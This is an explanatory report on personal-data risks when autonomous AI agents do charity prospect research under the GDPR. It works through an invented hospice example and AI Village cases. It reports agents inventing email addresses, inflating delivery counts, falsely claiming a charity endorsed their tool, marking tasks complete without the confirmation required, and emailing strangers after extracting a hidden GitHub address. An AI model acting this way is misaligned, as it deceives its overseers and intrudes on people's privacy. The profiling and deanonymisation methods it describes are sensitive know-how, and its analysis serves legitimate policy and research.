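# Personal data handling by autonomous AI agents in nonprofit and fundraising work

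## Fundraising records, AI agents and the basic legal terms

Charities that raise money from the public keep records on donors, who have given, and prospects, whom a charity considers possible donors even if they have never had contact with it. Fundraisers have long compiled these records by hand or paid specialists to do it. Some now pass part of the work to AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a goal over many steps using tools such as web search, email and databases. An agent looking for donors may look up and record details about people whom nobody at the charity has mentioned. Data protection law in the European Union and Britain applies to each of those steps.

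### What a charity keeps on people, and why

A donor's record starts with their name and address, the amount and date of the gift, and the appeal that prompted it. In Britain it often includes a Gift Aid declaration, the form that lets a charity reclaim tax on the donation. Over the years, staff add events attended, requests not to telephone, and notes of conversations. Some of those notes are delicate. For example, many people give to a hospice because a relative died in its care, and a fundraiser may write that down.

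A prospect's record consists mostly of estimates and facts from outside sources, such as the likely value of a house, company directorships, gifts to other causes, a friendship with a trustee, and a figure the charity might ask for. It is compiled through prospect research, which means finding out who might give to a charity, how much they could give and why they might want to. Charities do this research because a fundraiser has time to get to know only so many people, and a building appeal, for example, usually depends on a few large gifts. Blackbaud Institute's *Bridging the AI Effectiveness Gap*, published by a fundraising software company's research arm, describes how the Boys and Girls Club of the Tennessee Valley used an AI chat tool to find five people who might make a planned gift, typically a legacy. All five had above-average wealth ratings, but nothing in their past giving had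 suggested they were likely donors of this kind.

In an invented example, a hospice charity wants to build a new wing. Its fundraising manager gives an AI agent one instruction, which is to find people who might fund it. The agent returns 200 profiles, 40 of past donors and 160 of strangers. The past donors include Anne, who once gave £50, and the strangers include her brother Martin, who has never heard of the hospice.

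### How the agent got to Martin

*Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), defines an AI agent as a system that uses language models to meet a goal. A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it runs a loop that turns that text into actions, and personal data can enter or be stored at every step.

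1. Goal. The manager's instruction goes into the agent's context, which is the text the model reads before each step. Her sentence names nobody. If she attaches an export of the donor database, though, Anne's record comes in here with everyone else's.
2. Tool call. The model writes out a request, and the software carries it out. A web search for Anne's full name and town sends personal data out of the charity to a search company.
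3. Returned data. Usually the most data comes in here. The agent wanted to know about Anne. It gets a local newspaper story about her sponsored walk, which also mentions Martin, his building firm and their mother's last illness. The whole story goes into the context, including the parts that have nothing to do with the search.
4. Note to memory. Agent memory is text or data that an agent stores in one session and reads in later ones. The agent writes that Anne has a brother who owns a building firm, is probably wealthy and may feel a tie to hospice care. The newspaper printed the first part. The agent inferred the rest, and so created personal data that did not exist before.
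5. Next step. The model reads its enlarged context and chooses another action. It searches for Martin, and the loop starts again with him as its subject.

When Martin's profile reaches the manager, it is one of several copies. Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*, a law firm's account of the AEPD guide, distinguishes three places where an agent can keep data: short-term context, long-term stores and technical logs. The logs are easy to forget, but a trace, the stored log of an agent's steps, tool calls and the data those calls returned, may hold the entire newspaper story long after the manager has cut the profile to three lines. The companies that supply the model and the search may keep copies too. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*, another law firm's commentary on the guide, concludes that once an agent can plan,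 consult memory and call tools, both the life cycle of the data and the number of places open to attack change.

### Ordered, implied and needless collection

The agent gave the manager much more than the one thing she asked for, so it helps to sort the information it gathered by how it relates to her instruction.

Ordered collection means gathering data that a person told the agent to gather. If the manager had written "list everyone who has given to us in the past five years, with the amounts", the agent's reading of Anne's £50 gift would count as ordered, and she could point to the instruction that covered it.

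Implied collection is the gathering of personal data that nobody asked for but the goal requires. Finding people who might fund a building requires some names, some sign that each person could afford a large gift and some reason to think they might care. For Martin, that could mean his name, his firm and his own announcement that he had donated to a hospital appeal.

Needless collection is the gathering of data that serves neither the instruction nor the goal. Examples are Martin's divorce, his children's school, and Anne's mention, on an online tribute page, of her treatment for depression. What Anne wrote is also special category data, the GDPR's term for data on health, religion, politics, ethnicity, sexuality and similar matters, which the law protects more strictly. An agent can collect such details simply because they appear on the same page as something useful, and nothing in the basic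 loop discards them.

Unprompted collection is an agent's gathering or recording of personal data that no person told it to gather. It can be implied or needless, and the line between the two is open to dispute. A strict test is whether the task would fail without the item. The hospice can decide whether to approach Martin without knowing about his marriage, so the divorce fails the test, while his ownership of the firm probably passes. An experienced researcher might object that the divorce belongs to the goal because it directly affects what Martin can afford. But almost any fact about a person's life bears on whether they will give, so by that reasoning an agent with an open goal could collect almost anything.

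The sorting shows who chose to collect a fact, but it does not settle whether the collection was lawful, because a manager can order something illegal and an implied search can be proper. With ordered collection, a person decided in advance that the fact belonged in the charity's files. With the other two kinds, the agent decided, which is hard to tell from the finished profiles. Linklaters' *Agentic AI and data protection guidance from the Spanish AEPD* highlights the Spanish regulator's phrase for a wider version of this problem, the "illusion of reliability", in which an agent looks efficient and consistent while nobody properly understands or documents what it does.

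### Personal data, including published data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the European Union since May 2018. Britain kept the text as domestic law after leaving the EU, calling it the UK GDPR, and has since amended it without changing the basic terms much. American privacy law places much lighter obligations on charities.

Article 4 of the GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". The person must be living, so the mother's illness is not in itself personal data after her death, but a note that Anne nursed her through it is personal data about Anne. The information need not be private or even true, so the agent's guess that Martin is wealthy is personal data about him. "Processing" is also broad. It covers collecting, consulting, storing, combining and deleting data, so an agent that reads a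 page about Martin has processed his data even if it saves nothing.

The GDPR covers personal data on the open web, although fundraisers sometimes feel that anything anybody can read there must be free to use. The regulation's definition of personal data makes no exception for published information. Article 14 also requires an organisation that obtains data from somewhere other than the person to tell them the source and whether it was publicly accessible, a duty that would make no sense if published data fell outside the law.

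The EU's Court of Justice reached the same conclusion under the directive that preceded the GDPR. In *Satamedia* (2008), a Finnish company had printed public tax records on about 1.2 million people in a newspaper, and a partner firm offered the same figures by text message. The court held that data protection law covered the material even though the media had already published it. In *Google Spain* (2014), which concerned old newspaper notices of a debtor's property sale, the court explained why this matters. A search on a person's name brings together scattered facts, from which anyone can build a more or less detailed profile. An agent builds the profile itself, 200 times in the hospice's case, and then records it.

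Publication can still affect what a person might reasonably expect and whether a particular use is fair. Martin announced his hospital gift, so it should not surprise him that a fundraiser noticed it. But the hospice has to make that argument under the seven principles in Article 5.

| Principle | What it requires | In the hospice's case |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness, fairness and transparency | A legal ground for using the data, fair treatment, and openness with the person | The hospice needs a ground for profiling Martin, and normally has to tell him |
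| Purpose limitation | Collecting data for specified purposes, and no use incompatible with them | Anne gave her address to make a £50 gift; the hospice must justify using it to research her wealth |
| Data minimisation | Using only the personal data necessary for the stated purpose | Martin's divorce should not be in the file |
| Accuracy | Keeping data correct, and putting errors right | The hospice must fix a profile that confuses Martin with a namesake |
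| Storage limitation | Keeping data in identifiable form no longer than the purpose needs | Once the hospice has paid for the wing, it needs a fresh reason to keep 160 strangers on file |
| Integrity and confidentiality | Protecting data against loss, leaks and misuse | The agent's memory and traces need protection as well as the donor database |
| Accountability | Being able to demonstrate compliance with the other principles | The hospice needs evidence of what its agent collected and why |

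### Who answers for what the agent does

These duties fall mainly on the controller, the organisation or person that decides why and how personal data is used and is legally responsible for that use. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf and on its instructions, under a written contract. Two organisations that decide together why and how to use the data are joint controllers.

The hospice is the controller of all 200 profiles. According to Linklaters' summary of the Spanish guidance, the other companies' roles depend on what they do. A service that processes personal data to make the agent work, such as the model's host, will typically be a processor. An outside body whose register the agent consults is more likely to be a controller in its own right, so data passes from one controller to another.

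The agent is neither a controller nor a processor. The GDPR's definitions cover people, companies, public authorities and other bodies, and an agent is software with no legal standing of its own. The manager did not choose Martin, but she chose the goal and the tools, and the hospice chose to use an agent. According to Inside Privacy, the AEPD's position is that an agent may carry out operations on its own, but they remain attributable to the organisation that deploys it and determines the purposes and essential means. The ICO, the British regulator, takes the same view in *Data protection and privacy risks*. Under the opposite rule, a charity could shed its duties by giving its agent looser instructions.

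Volunteers make the question harder. Suppose a supporter of the hospice tells the agent on her own phone to find donors for the new wing. If the hospice asked her to do this research and told her how, she is acting much as an employee would, and the hospice is the controller. But the company behind her agent is then handling data for the hospice without a contract between them, and the profiles are stored in an account the hospice cannot access. Staff can create the same problems by using personal accounts. In the Blackbaud Institute's American survey, 24% of organisations used only free versions of AI tools.

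If the hospice knew nothing about it, the volunteer is the controller, because she decided why and how to use the data. The GDPR exempts "purely personal or household" activity, but fundraising for an organisation hardly fits that description, and good intentions do not help much. In *Lindqvist* (2003), a volunteer in a Swedish parish had put up web pages about her fellow parish workers and mentioned that one of them had injured her foot. The Court of Justice held that the household exemption did not cover her, because she had published the pages to the whole internet, and that the reference to the injury was health data.

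Most real cases probably lie between these two, with the charity encouraging its volunteers to look for donors and leaving the method to them. The closest precedent comes from Finland, where Jehovah's Witnesses going door to door kept notes on the people they met, including their beliefs and family circumstances. In 2018 the Court of Justice held that the religious community was a joint controller with its members because it organised, coordinated and encouraged the preaching. The community did not need to have seen the notes or given written instructions about them. No agents were involved, but the reasoning depends on who organises the activity, so it extends easily to cases where they are. A hospice that recruits volunteers to find donors could be jointly responsible for profiles it has never seen. Once it copies a volunteer's list into its own database, it is certainly the controller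 of that copy, however the list was made.

### How many nonprofits use agents

In the largest 2026 survey with a figure for agents in fundraising, 1.2% of 826 nonprofits used them for that purpose, and only at the most basic level. Mansfield (2026), whose organisation Nonprofit Tech for Good sells AI training, reported the result in January. Figures for agents in general are higher. *84% of charities use AI but only 23% use it strategically* (Lake, 2026) reported that 14% of 118 respondents used agentic AI for any purpose, based on a small sample of individuals surveyed by the British body Charity Digital between July and September. *Nonprofits at Work 2026* (Okta, 2026), from a company that sells security software for managing agents, reported that 13% of nonprofits were deploying agents and another 39% were piloting or experimenting with them. *AI adoption among charities shows no sign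 of slowing down* (Amar, 2026) gave a higher interim figure of 29% from more than 240 responses, but it included charities "using or exploring" agents. Mansfield's figure is the most relevant to a case like the hospice's, but it is also the oldest, so the share of nonprofits using agents to raise money may well have grown since.

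## What autonomous agents have done in real charity projects

Few charities use agents to raise money, so much of the detailed evidence on how agents behave with a charitable goal comes from one experiment, the AI Village. Sage, an American charity that publishes as AI Digest, has run it since April 2025. Each agent has a computer, internet access, an email account and a place in a group chat. The operators set a goal, usually a new one each week, and mostly leave the agents alone. Anyone can watch the agents work and read their logs, so outsiders can check which steps a person ordered and which the agents chose.

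### The first fundraiser

The Village's first goal was to raise as much money for charity as possible. Four agents worked on it for about two hours a day over 30 days and raised $1,984. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* reports that $1,481 went to Helen Keller International and $503 to the Malaria Consortium. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, did most of the useful work. It set up a donation page, ran a Twitter account and sent out a press release. Tekofsky (2026) explains in *More capable AI, less money raised* that donations came mainly from people already watching the experiment, so the agents had little need to look for prospects.

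Sonnet decided to email its donors because thanking people tends to bring in more gifts. It drafted the message and then made up an address. A human had to tell it that the address was not real.

### Emails to charities and journalists

In October 2025 the operators told the agents to reduce global poverty as much as they could. The agents built a web tool that helps people find out which benefits they can claim, and planned to promote it on Reddit. When Reddit blocked them, one agent called for a switch to email, which the operators had not mentioned when they set the goal. According to AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025), the agents sorted charities into three priority tiers, kept a tracking sheet and wrote to more than 50 organisations by the end of the day. The next day they sent follow-ups with "TODAY ONLY" deadlines.

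In November the agents had to create a popular daily puzzle game, and they again emailed people, this time games journalists, podcast hosts and hospital groups. Tekofsky reports in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that the Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails across the two goals. Only a few dozen reached anyone, because the agents had invented most of the addresses.

The agents' own count was much more favourable. In AI Digest's *Create a popular daily puzzle game like Wordle*, a summary written by a model, one agent reports that all 60 of its emails to healthcare organisations arrived. It had guessed addresses beginning "wellness@" and counted every email that did not bounce as delivered. The lack of a bounce is weak evidence that anybody read an email, and Tekofsky's figure is probably closer to the truth. Guessed department addresses like these raise fewer privacy problems than a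 named person's address because they usually identify nobody.

Most of the emails contained false claims. Heifer International, an anti-poverty charity, had replied twice about the benefits tool and declined both times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool. In later emails, this became a claim that Heifer was deploying the tool globally, which Claude Opus 4.1 repeated even though its memory contained a note of the refusal. Sonnet 4.5 also wrote that a senior director at Heifer had tested the tool. This was probably personal data, since readers could work out who held the post.

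### The email to Rob Pike

On 22 December 2025, Adam Binksmith, one of the Village's creators, told ten agents to do random acts of kindness. In his message, which appears in AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), he asked for as many acts as possible by the end of the week, for a variety of people. An act counted only if the recipient confirmed they appreciated it. He named no recipients and did not suggest email.

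Claude Opus 4.5 chose to thank programmers. On Christmas Day it picked Rob Pike, who helped create the Go programming language and the UTF-8 text encoding. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (Willison, 2025) reconstructs what the agent did from its log, which Willison extracted from the data behind the Village's public website.

| Log entry (UTC) | What the agent did | What the operators had asked for |
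|---|---|---|
| Before 18:37 | Chose thank-you emails as its act of kindness, and Pike as its third recipient that day | Kindness to a variety of people, by any method |
| 18:37 | Took Pike's address from public code records and typed it into a new email | Nothing about finding addresses |
| 18:39 to 18:42 | Wrote a subject line and six paragraphs on his career | Nothing about researching anyone's career |
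| 18:43 | Sent the email and checked that its count of sent messages had risen from 58 to 59 | Confirmation that the recipient appreciated the act |
| 18:43 | Added Pike to a table of names, addresses and times, and began looking for a fourth recipient | As many acts as possible, but no list of people |

The agent found the address on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Users can hide their email address on their profile, but the record of each change they make to a project may still contain it. Adding ".patch" to the record's web address displays the email address. Opus had worked this out the day before, according to AI Digest's summary. Pike's address was public in that anyone who knew this method could read it, but he is unlikely to have put it there to invite email from strangers.

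Nobody had told the agent to collect anything about Pike, so all of this collection was unprompted. The goal did not require Pike's address either, because the agents could have been kind to people who had already written to them, and some did answer requests from viewers. It is harder to settle whether the goal implied collection in the hospice's case, because its agent cannot find new donors without identifying somebody.

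The agent also marked the act "COMPLETE" as soon as it had sent the email, although Binksmith had said that only appreciated acts would count. It could count sent emails immediately, but appreciation depended on a reply that might never come. A fundraising agent could easily do the same, counting profiles or messages instead of gifts because they accumulate faster.

According to AI Digest's summary, again written by a model, the agents sent hundreds of these emails and received one confirmed positive response, from someone with a chair-caning business. Guido van Rossum, the creator of the Python programming language, replied "Stop." Another developer, Dan Abramov, asked an agent to tell the whole Village that spam was not kindness. Pike wrote on Bluesky that he could not remember the last time he had been so angry. He was complaining about the AI industry and its machines thanking him, and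 did not mention how the agent had got his address.

The log also created a privacy problem because the data Willison downloaded included Pike's full address, which he removed before publishing his account. The email carried a notice that conversations with the agent would be public by default. Because of one thank-you note, Pike's address ended up in the agent's working notes, its table of recipients and a trace that anyone could download.

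### The argument over human review

Willison faulted the experiment for letting agents email strangers without a person checking the messages first. He had little interest in whether the emails were accurate, and thought it obvious that agents would make mistakes. He thought a human should always make the decision to take up a stranger's time. He also disliked the signature "Claude Opus 4.5", which led some people to blame Anthropic, although Anthropic had no part in running the experiment.

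Binksmith replied that the agents had not emailed many people until recently, and that they needed accounts because the project tests how well they handle real-world tasks. He thought the emails had wasted very little of anyone's time, but accepted that Sage should probably have changed the agents' instructions sooner, when they began writing to organisations about poverty. He also defended watching how agents pursue open-ended goals as "generally valuable and important", a remark Hawking quotes in *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’*.

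Willison's argument is stronger, mainly because Sage had already been warned. Tekofsky's article on the 300 emails came out on 21 November, more than a month before Christmas. It dealt with whether the agents had lied, and treated the invented addresses as lucky because they had kept most of the emails from reaching anyone. By December, invented addresses no longer prevented delivery, because Opus 4.5 could find real ones and checked its work. A more capable agent is likely to make fewer factual errors, but it is also better at reaching people who have not asked to hear from it.

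In Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, the operators describe the Village as an existence proof, which can show that a behaviour happens but not how common it is. Each model runs as a single copy with its own accumulated memory, and a fresh copy might have acted differently. Still, several agents sent unsolicited email under three different goals without human prompting.

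### The approval tool

On 26 December Binksmith told the agents not to email anyone who had not contacted them first. Some agents began preparing contributions to other people's software projects instead, and he ruled those out too. Willison at first thought it would be better to cut off the agents' email accounts, but then realised that instructions would be necessary anyway, since an agent with a web browser could sign up for a free account elsewhere.

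In April 2026 the operators added a tool for requesting approval. Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that an agent must submit the recipient and the content before it contacts a real person or posts on a website meant for people. A human then approves or refuses the request based on whether the message would provide "substantial value to the human recipient". Sage chose this test because agents often overestimated how much people would value hearing from them, or did not consider it at all. Agents don't need approval to answer people who wrote to them first, or to contact AI systems outside the Village.

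The test would probably have stopped the email to Pike. The test would be harder to apply to a request for money, which mainly benefits someone other than the recipient. The hospice could argue that Martin would be glad to hear about the new wing, but a fundraiser with a target to meet is not the best judge of that.

The rule also covers only contacting people and posting. An agent could still pick out Pike, find his hidden address and write both into its memory, which persists from one goal to the next. It would have to do some of this before asking permission, because the request must name a recipient. A refusal would stop the email but wouldn't delete the record. The hospice's agent could likewise compile all 200 profiles without asking, because it wouldn't be contacting anyone.

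### The 2026 fundraiser

For the Village's first anniversary, its agents raised money for Doctors Without Borders. According to AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase*, they had raised $300 when the approval tool was introduced and finished with $510 from 17 donors. The agents built a 29-page website, two games and a trivia quiz, and made videos.

The rule did hinder the agents. A bug lost every request on the first day, and approvals were slow after that. During the campaign, one of the agents, Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026), wrote in *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village* that it and its teammates had submitted several requests and were still waiting for an answer.

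The drop of almost three quarters in income, from $1,984 in 2025 to $510 in 2026, can't be attributed to the rule alone because too much else had changed. In 2025 viewers could talk to the agents, help them and follow their progress, and those viewers gave most of the money. By 2026 the operators had closed the chat to humans. Tekofsky adds that an AI-run fundraiser was no longer much of a novelty, and that the agents aimed most of their promotion at other AI agents, which were unlikely to donate. Unsolicited email also hadn't been the main source of income in the first campaign. The rule may have reduced donations, but measuring its effect would take two similar campaigns at the same time, one with the rule and one without.

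The two totals are also weak evidence about whether agents are worth using for fundraising. By June 2026 the Village cost roughly $10,000 a month to run, far more than it had ever raised, but Sage runs it for research.

The agents had another charitable goal that month, and one group responded by building a website of first-aid guides, according to AI Digest's *Reduce global suffering as much as you can!* (2026). This was useful work that required no personal data, and AI Digest reports no attempt to write to strangers about the site. The agents themselves put its measured reach at about zero.

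### A commercial fundraiser with an assigned list

Givzey, an American company, sells AI fundraisers under the name Version2.ai. The charity gives each AI fundraiser a portfolio of about 1,000 people, and the agent decides what to send them and when. It writes by text and email, and can also send videos of an avatar or notes in robotic handwriting. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can AI Raise Money and Not Replace Humans?* (2025), a fundraiser at the Illinois Institute of Technology said she let the agent work so freely because it could use only approved material and did not search the web. It is unclear whether the same limits apply to the company's 2026 products.

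An agent of this kind could write to Anne if the hospice put her in its portfolio. It could not find the newspaper story about her sponsored walk, so it could not find Martin through her. The hospice would also not get the new names that the manager's instruction was meant to produce.

The reported sums are far larger than the Village's. Givzey (2026) announced in March that its agents had raised more than $10 million, including one gift of $100,000. Five months later, the total had passed $20 million across 200 client organisations, according to Pulse 2.0's *Givzey*. The NonProfit Times' *Autonomous AI Fundraisers Already Raising Millions* describes a hospital foundation whose agent raised $175,052 from 1,282 gifts in its first year, an average of about $137 a gift.

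All these totals come from the company or its clients, and they do not show how much the same people would have given anyway. The results also depend on which people the agent is assigned. William & Mary, a university in Virginia, started cautiously by assigning its agent non-donors and people unlikely to give much. Bucknell, another university, assigned stronger prospects and raised over $250,000; Givzey had expected at most $60,000. Givzey also says about 43% of the donors its agents engaged gave more than the year before, but that figure is hard to interpret without a comparison group.

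The company reports that only 0.1% of donors opted out. Even if that is right, many people who dislike a message ignore it instead of opting out. The recipients also had some existing connection with the institution, often as former students, so the figure is weak evidence of how 160 strangers would react to a hospice they had never heard of.

Limiting the sources did not give staff control over each message. The Illinois fundraiser had "a moment of panic" when her agent made a year-end video and texted it to everyone in its portfolio before she had seen it. The agent had used only approved content, and she was happy with the result. The Village's rule would have required a person to decide before a mailing like that went out, while Givzey's design relied on earlier decisions about the content and the recipients.

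Some outside information can still enter the system when an agent works from a closed list. *The A.I. That's Already Raising Money* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2024) describes early tests in which donors had to opt in and the agent could react to changes on their LinkedIn pages. If a former student added a badge showing that they were looking for work, the agent could offer to introduce them to the university's careers service. The donor may well welcome the offer, but the fundraising office also learns that they have probably lost their job or want to leave it.

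The early version also recorded every interaction with a donor, which made Dan Frezza, who runs fundraising at the College of Charleston, uneasy. Over his career, donors had told him very personal things that he deliberately kept out of their files, and he did not yet know how to make an AI fundraiser do the same.

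## How an agent builds a profile of a donor from public sources

An agent that works from an assigned list, like Givzey's, can learn only a limited amount about the people on it. The hospice's agent can search the whole web and builds each profile in six stages. It starts from a name and one or two other facts, searches, picks out the pages about the right person, extracts facts from them, infers things the pages do not state, and scores the person for wealth and willingness to give. Human researchers follow much the same process. Each stage uses the previous stage's results without checking them, so an early mistake can reach the final score without being marked as doubtful.

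Suppose another man with Martin's full name lives in the same county, and sold a housebuilding company a few years ago.

| Stage | What the agent does | Error | What passes to the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting facts | Takes Martin's name, trade and county from the story about Anne's walk | The facts fit two men | An ambiguous description |
| Search | Looks for the name together with "builder" | The search engine ranks the richer man first | Mostly pages about the namesake |
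| Matching | Attaches a report of the company's £6 million sale to Martin | False match | Every fact on that page |
| Extraction | Copies out the price, and a line about the seller's gift to his parish church | Misses that he owned only a third of the company | £6 million instead of £2 million |
| Inference | Concludes that Martin is rich, religious and generous | Records guesses as facts | A description that fits neither man |
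| Score | Gives him 9 out of 10 for wealth and 8 for willingness | Two numbers hide the doubts behind them | A suggested request for £100,000 |

The fundraiser invites Martin to lunch and asks for the £100,000. Martin runs a small firm with a van on finance, and he now knows that a hospice he had never heard of has been looking into his money. Anne's record changes too, because having a multimillionaire brother makes her look like a better prospect. The namesake is the least likely to find out, because if he asked the hospice what it held on him, staff would probably see Martin's address on the record and tell him they had nothing.

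When fundraisers use outside data to rank existing supporters, they call this last stage wealth screening. The British regulator has fined charities for doing it secretly.

### Attaching pages to the right person

A false match does more damage than most errors because it adds a whole page of facts about the wrong person to the donor's profile. *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (2026) describes a system that searches for bad press about people as part of money-laundering checks, and lists common names as a persistent problem. The system may merge two people who share a name, or fail to connect records that list one person under different versions of their name.

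Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *ProfileFoundry*, measured how models handle such cases. They generated synthetic people, including relatives with the same surname and address, so they knew which records belonged together. Three models each judged 540 pairs of records and could answer match, no match, or refer the case to a human. With complete evidence, the models were right 95% to 100% of the time. The researchers also included 160 pairs with too little evidence to decide. Grok 4.3 declared a match anyway in 0.6% of these, GPT-5.4 in 7.5% and Kimi K2.6 in 38%.

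On 40 other pairs, which had gaps but enough evidence to decide, GPT-5.4 still referred 80% to a human, while Kimi referred none. A charity that picks the more cautious model will have more cases to review by hand. Martin's case would be one of them, because a name, a trade and a county are thin evidence.

One false match can also make the next more likely. Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar*, asked models whether a new record belonged to a French company, and varied only the number of the company's confirmed records the models could see. Claude Sonnet 5 wrongly accepted 0.5% of records from similarly named companies when it saw one confirmed record, and 24.5% when it saw sixteen. A longer profile contains more details that another person's record might resemble. When the researchers added one wrong record to the profile, the models generally became more likely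 to accept others from the same wrong company.

The effect of profile size disappeared on Czech and Bulgarian data, where one record with a full address was enough to identify the company. The study did not test records about people. If the same pattern holds for them, the namesake's golf club and school board seat would end up in Martin's file along with the namesake's £6 million.

### How much an agent finds

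*Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts what an agent can learn about a person into three tiers. The first is stated information, such as an email address on a staff page. The second is information inferred from one source, such as a rough age from a remark about a childhood television programme. The third is aggregated information, such as a person's weekly routine, which emerges only when the agent combines several sources. The researchers asked 60 people to rate how invasive each tier felt, and the ratings rose from the first tier to the third. Participants disagreed widely on whether a stranger's systematic search of public information was an invasion.

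The team then built an agent and gave it the names and affiliations of 30 computer scientists who had consented. People checked every fact by hand. In a second test, 30 volunteers from more varied backgrounds checked the facts about themselves.

| Who searched | Subjects | Facts per person | Facts correct | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro | Computer scientists | 96 | 93% | 21 minutes |
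| Agent using GPT-4o | Computer scientists | 70 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| Agent using GPT-4.1 | Computer scientists | 101 | 79% | 14 minutes |
| Doctoral students, by hand | Computer scientists | 15 | 100% | 18 minutes |
| Agent using GPT-4.1 | Volunteers | 68 | 92% | 6 minutes |

Chen and colleagues summarise this as over 90% accuracy within 10 minutes for less than $3, but those figures come from different runs. The $3 figure is for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which took about 20 minutes, although the faster runs processed less text and probably cost no more. Newer models have since replaced all the ones tested, so an agent built today would likely do better.

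At 93% accuracy, a profile of 96 facts still contains about seven errors. In the volunteer test, only 70% of the web addresses were correct, so the agent sometimes gave a bad source for a correct fact, which makes checking harder. The subjects were computer scientists, who keep detailed public records of their careers, and Chen and colleagues warn that their results may be an upper limit. A builder like Martin has fewer public records, and more of the ones an agent finds could belong to somebody else.

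Accuracy also depended on the kind of fact. Averaged over four models, the agent was right in 97% of its claims about accomplishments but only 52% of those about personality, values and beliefs. The second figure ranged from 21% with GPT-4.1 to 100% with GPT-4o. Two of the four models found nothing about assets and income, which a fundraiser most wants to know about.

A fundraising agent will therefore usually have to infer wealth, and it can sometimes do this accurately. For one volunteer, the agent estimated disposable income and a wealth bracket from public posts about restaurants, and also located the family home. The volunteer was shocked and confirmed that the conclusions were right. This is only one case, and the researchers do not report how often such estimates fail.

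### People who did not give their names

Anne may have signed her comment about depression with a nickname. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, 2026) tested how well a nickname hides someone's identity. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. They summarised what each user had posted, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and asked an agent with web search to identify each person. It identified 226 of them, or 67%, and 90% of the names it proposed were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

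The agent also identified 9 of 33 scientists from interviews that Anthropic had partly redacted before publication. It named two others whose records did not quite fit. The researchers had to judge these matches by hand, so the true rate is uncertain. They point out that the Hacker News profiles were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts, because people who link to their LinkedIn page are not trying to hide. In two smaller samples from Reddit, the agent identified 25% and 52% of the users.

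Lermen and colleagues separate two kinds of mistake. An agent can pick the wrong person when the right one is there to find, or it can name somebody when no right answer exists. Precision, the share of its answers that are correct, depends on both:

precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of cases in which a true match exists. T is how often the agent finds that match, M is how often it picks a wrong one instead, and F is how often it offers a match when none exists. The same arithmetic applies when the hospice's agent looks for past donations. Suppose, for illustration, that T is 70% and M and F are both 5%. If half the prospects have a large gift on public record, about 88% of the gifts the agent attributes to people will be theirs. If only one in twenty has, the figure drops to 41%, even though the agent's error rates are the same. Few people have such a gift on record,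 so a fundraising agent will often search when there is no true match to find.

An agent can avoid many misidentifications by giving no answer when it is unsure. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested models on 822 synthetic interviews based on real people, and the best identified 47% to 48% of them. In the six strongest set-ups with web search, 18% to 45% of all proposed names were right, compared with 89% to 97% of the names the model had marked as high confidence. If donor profiles leave out these confidence markings, a manager cannot tell which profiles to trust.

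Wen and Li also told the models to respect privacy. The models then named far fewer people, but in 37% of the answers that withheld a name, the agent had already retrieved it. In the hospice's case, the name would be left out of the profile but would still be in the agent's trace.

Agents sometimes identify people without being asked. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents an anonymised dataset and a second source with overlapping details. Even when the task was ordinary analysis, Claude 4.5 linked the data to the right individual in 16 of 20 cases. If a hospice asked an agent to find themes in an anonymous survey, with the donor list in the same folder, the agent could also return the respondents' names.

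### What changes when research is cheap

Lermen and colleagues argue that their agent uses clues a skilled investigator would also notice, and that the main change is that identifying people takes less work. They say "practical obscurity" used to protect pseudonymous users, because someone could have identified most of them but it took too much work to identify everyone.

The time it took to research each person protected prospects' privacy in the same way, although nobody designed it as a privacy rule. At the doctoral students' pace of 18 minutes each, 200 profiles would take a researcher 60 hours. A hospice with one part-time researcher would not attempt that. She would choose perhaps 20 people, each for a reason such as a past gift or an introduction from a trustee. She would not have chosen Martin.

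At $3 each, all 200 profiles cost $600, and the agent can work on many at once. This makes it easier for the charity to research everyone first and then decide whom to approach. As a result, it also holds files on the people it rejects.

Checking profiles has not become quicker in the same way. Two hundred profiles of 96 facts contain about 19,000 facts, and at the Gemini agent's error rate about 1,300 of them would be wrong. Even with a research team, Chen and colleagues kept their sample to 30 people because verifying the facts by hand took so much labour. A charity could use the hours the agent saves to check its facts, but it probably bought the agent to free those hours for other work.

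### What gifts, memberships and addresses reveal

People rarely publish their religion or medical history outright, but an agent can infer these and other special category data from facts that look like ordinary prospect research. A synagogue thanks its donors by name, a runner's sponsorship page explains that she is raising money for the kidney unit that treated her, and a political party's local branch lists its committee. An address can also imply someone's religion or health if it belongs to a vicarage or a care home.

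These conclusions are useful to fundraisers because people often give to causes connected with their faith or their family's illnesses. An agent looking for willingness to give is therefore likely to collect facts about illness and grief, even if its instructions don't mention health.

The conclusions are often weak. A parent may give to a Catholic school because it is the nearest good one, and the namesake may have paid for the church roof because his daughter was getting married there. Accurate guesses are also a problem. *InferPriv* (2026), a test of assistants that answer messages on a user's behalf, counts a message as a privacy violation if it lets the recipient infer a sensitive fact, whether stated or implied, because nobody can undo the disclosure. By that standard, removing the word "depression" from Anne's profile would achieve little if it still listed her gifts to two mental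 health charities and her membership of a support group.

### How relatives enter the record

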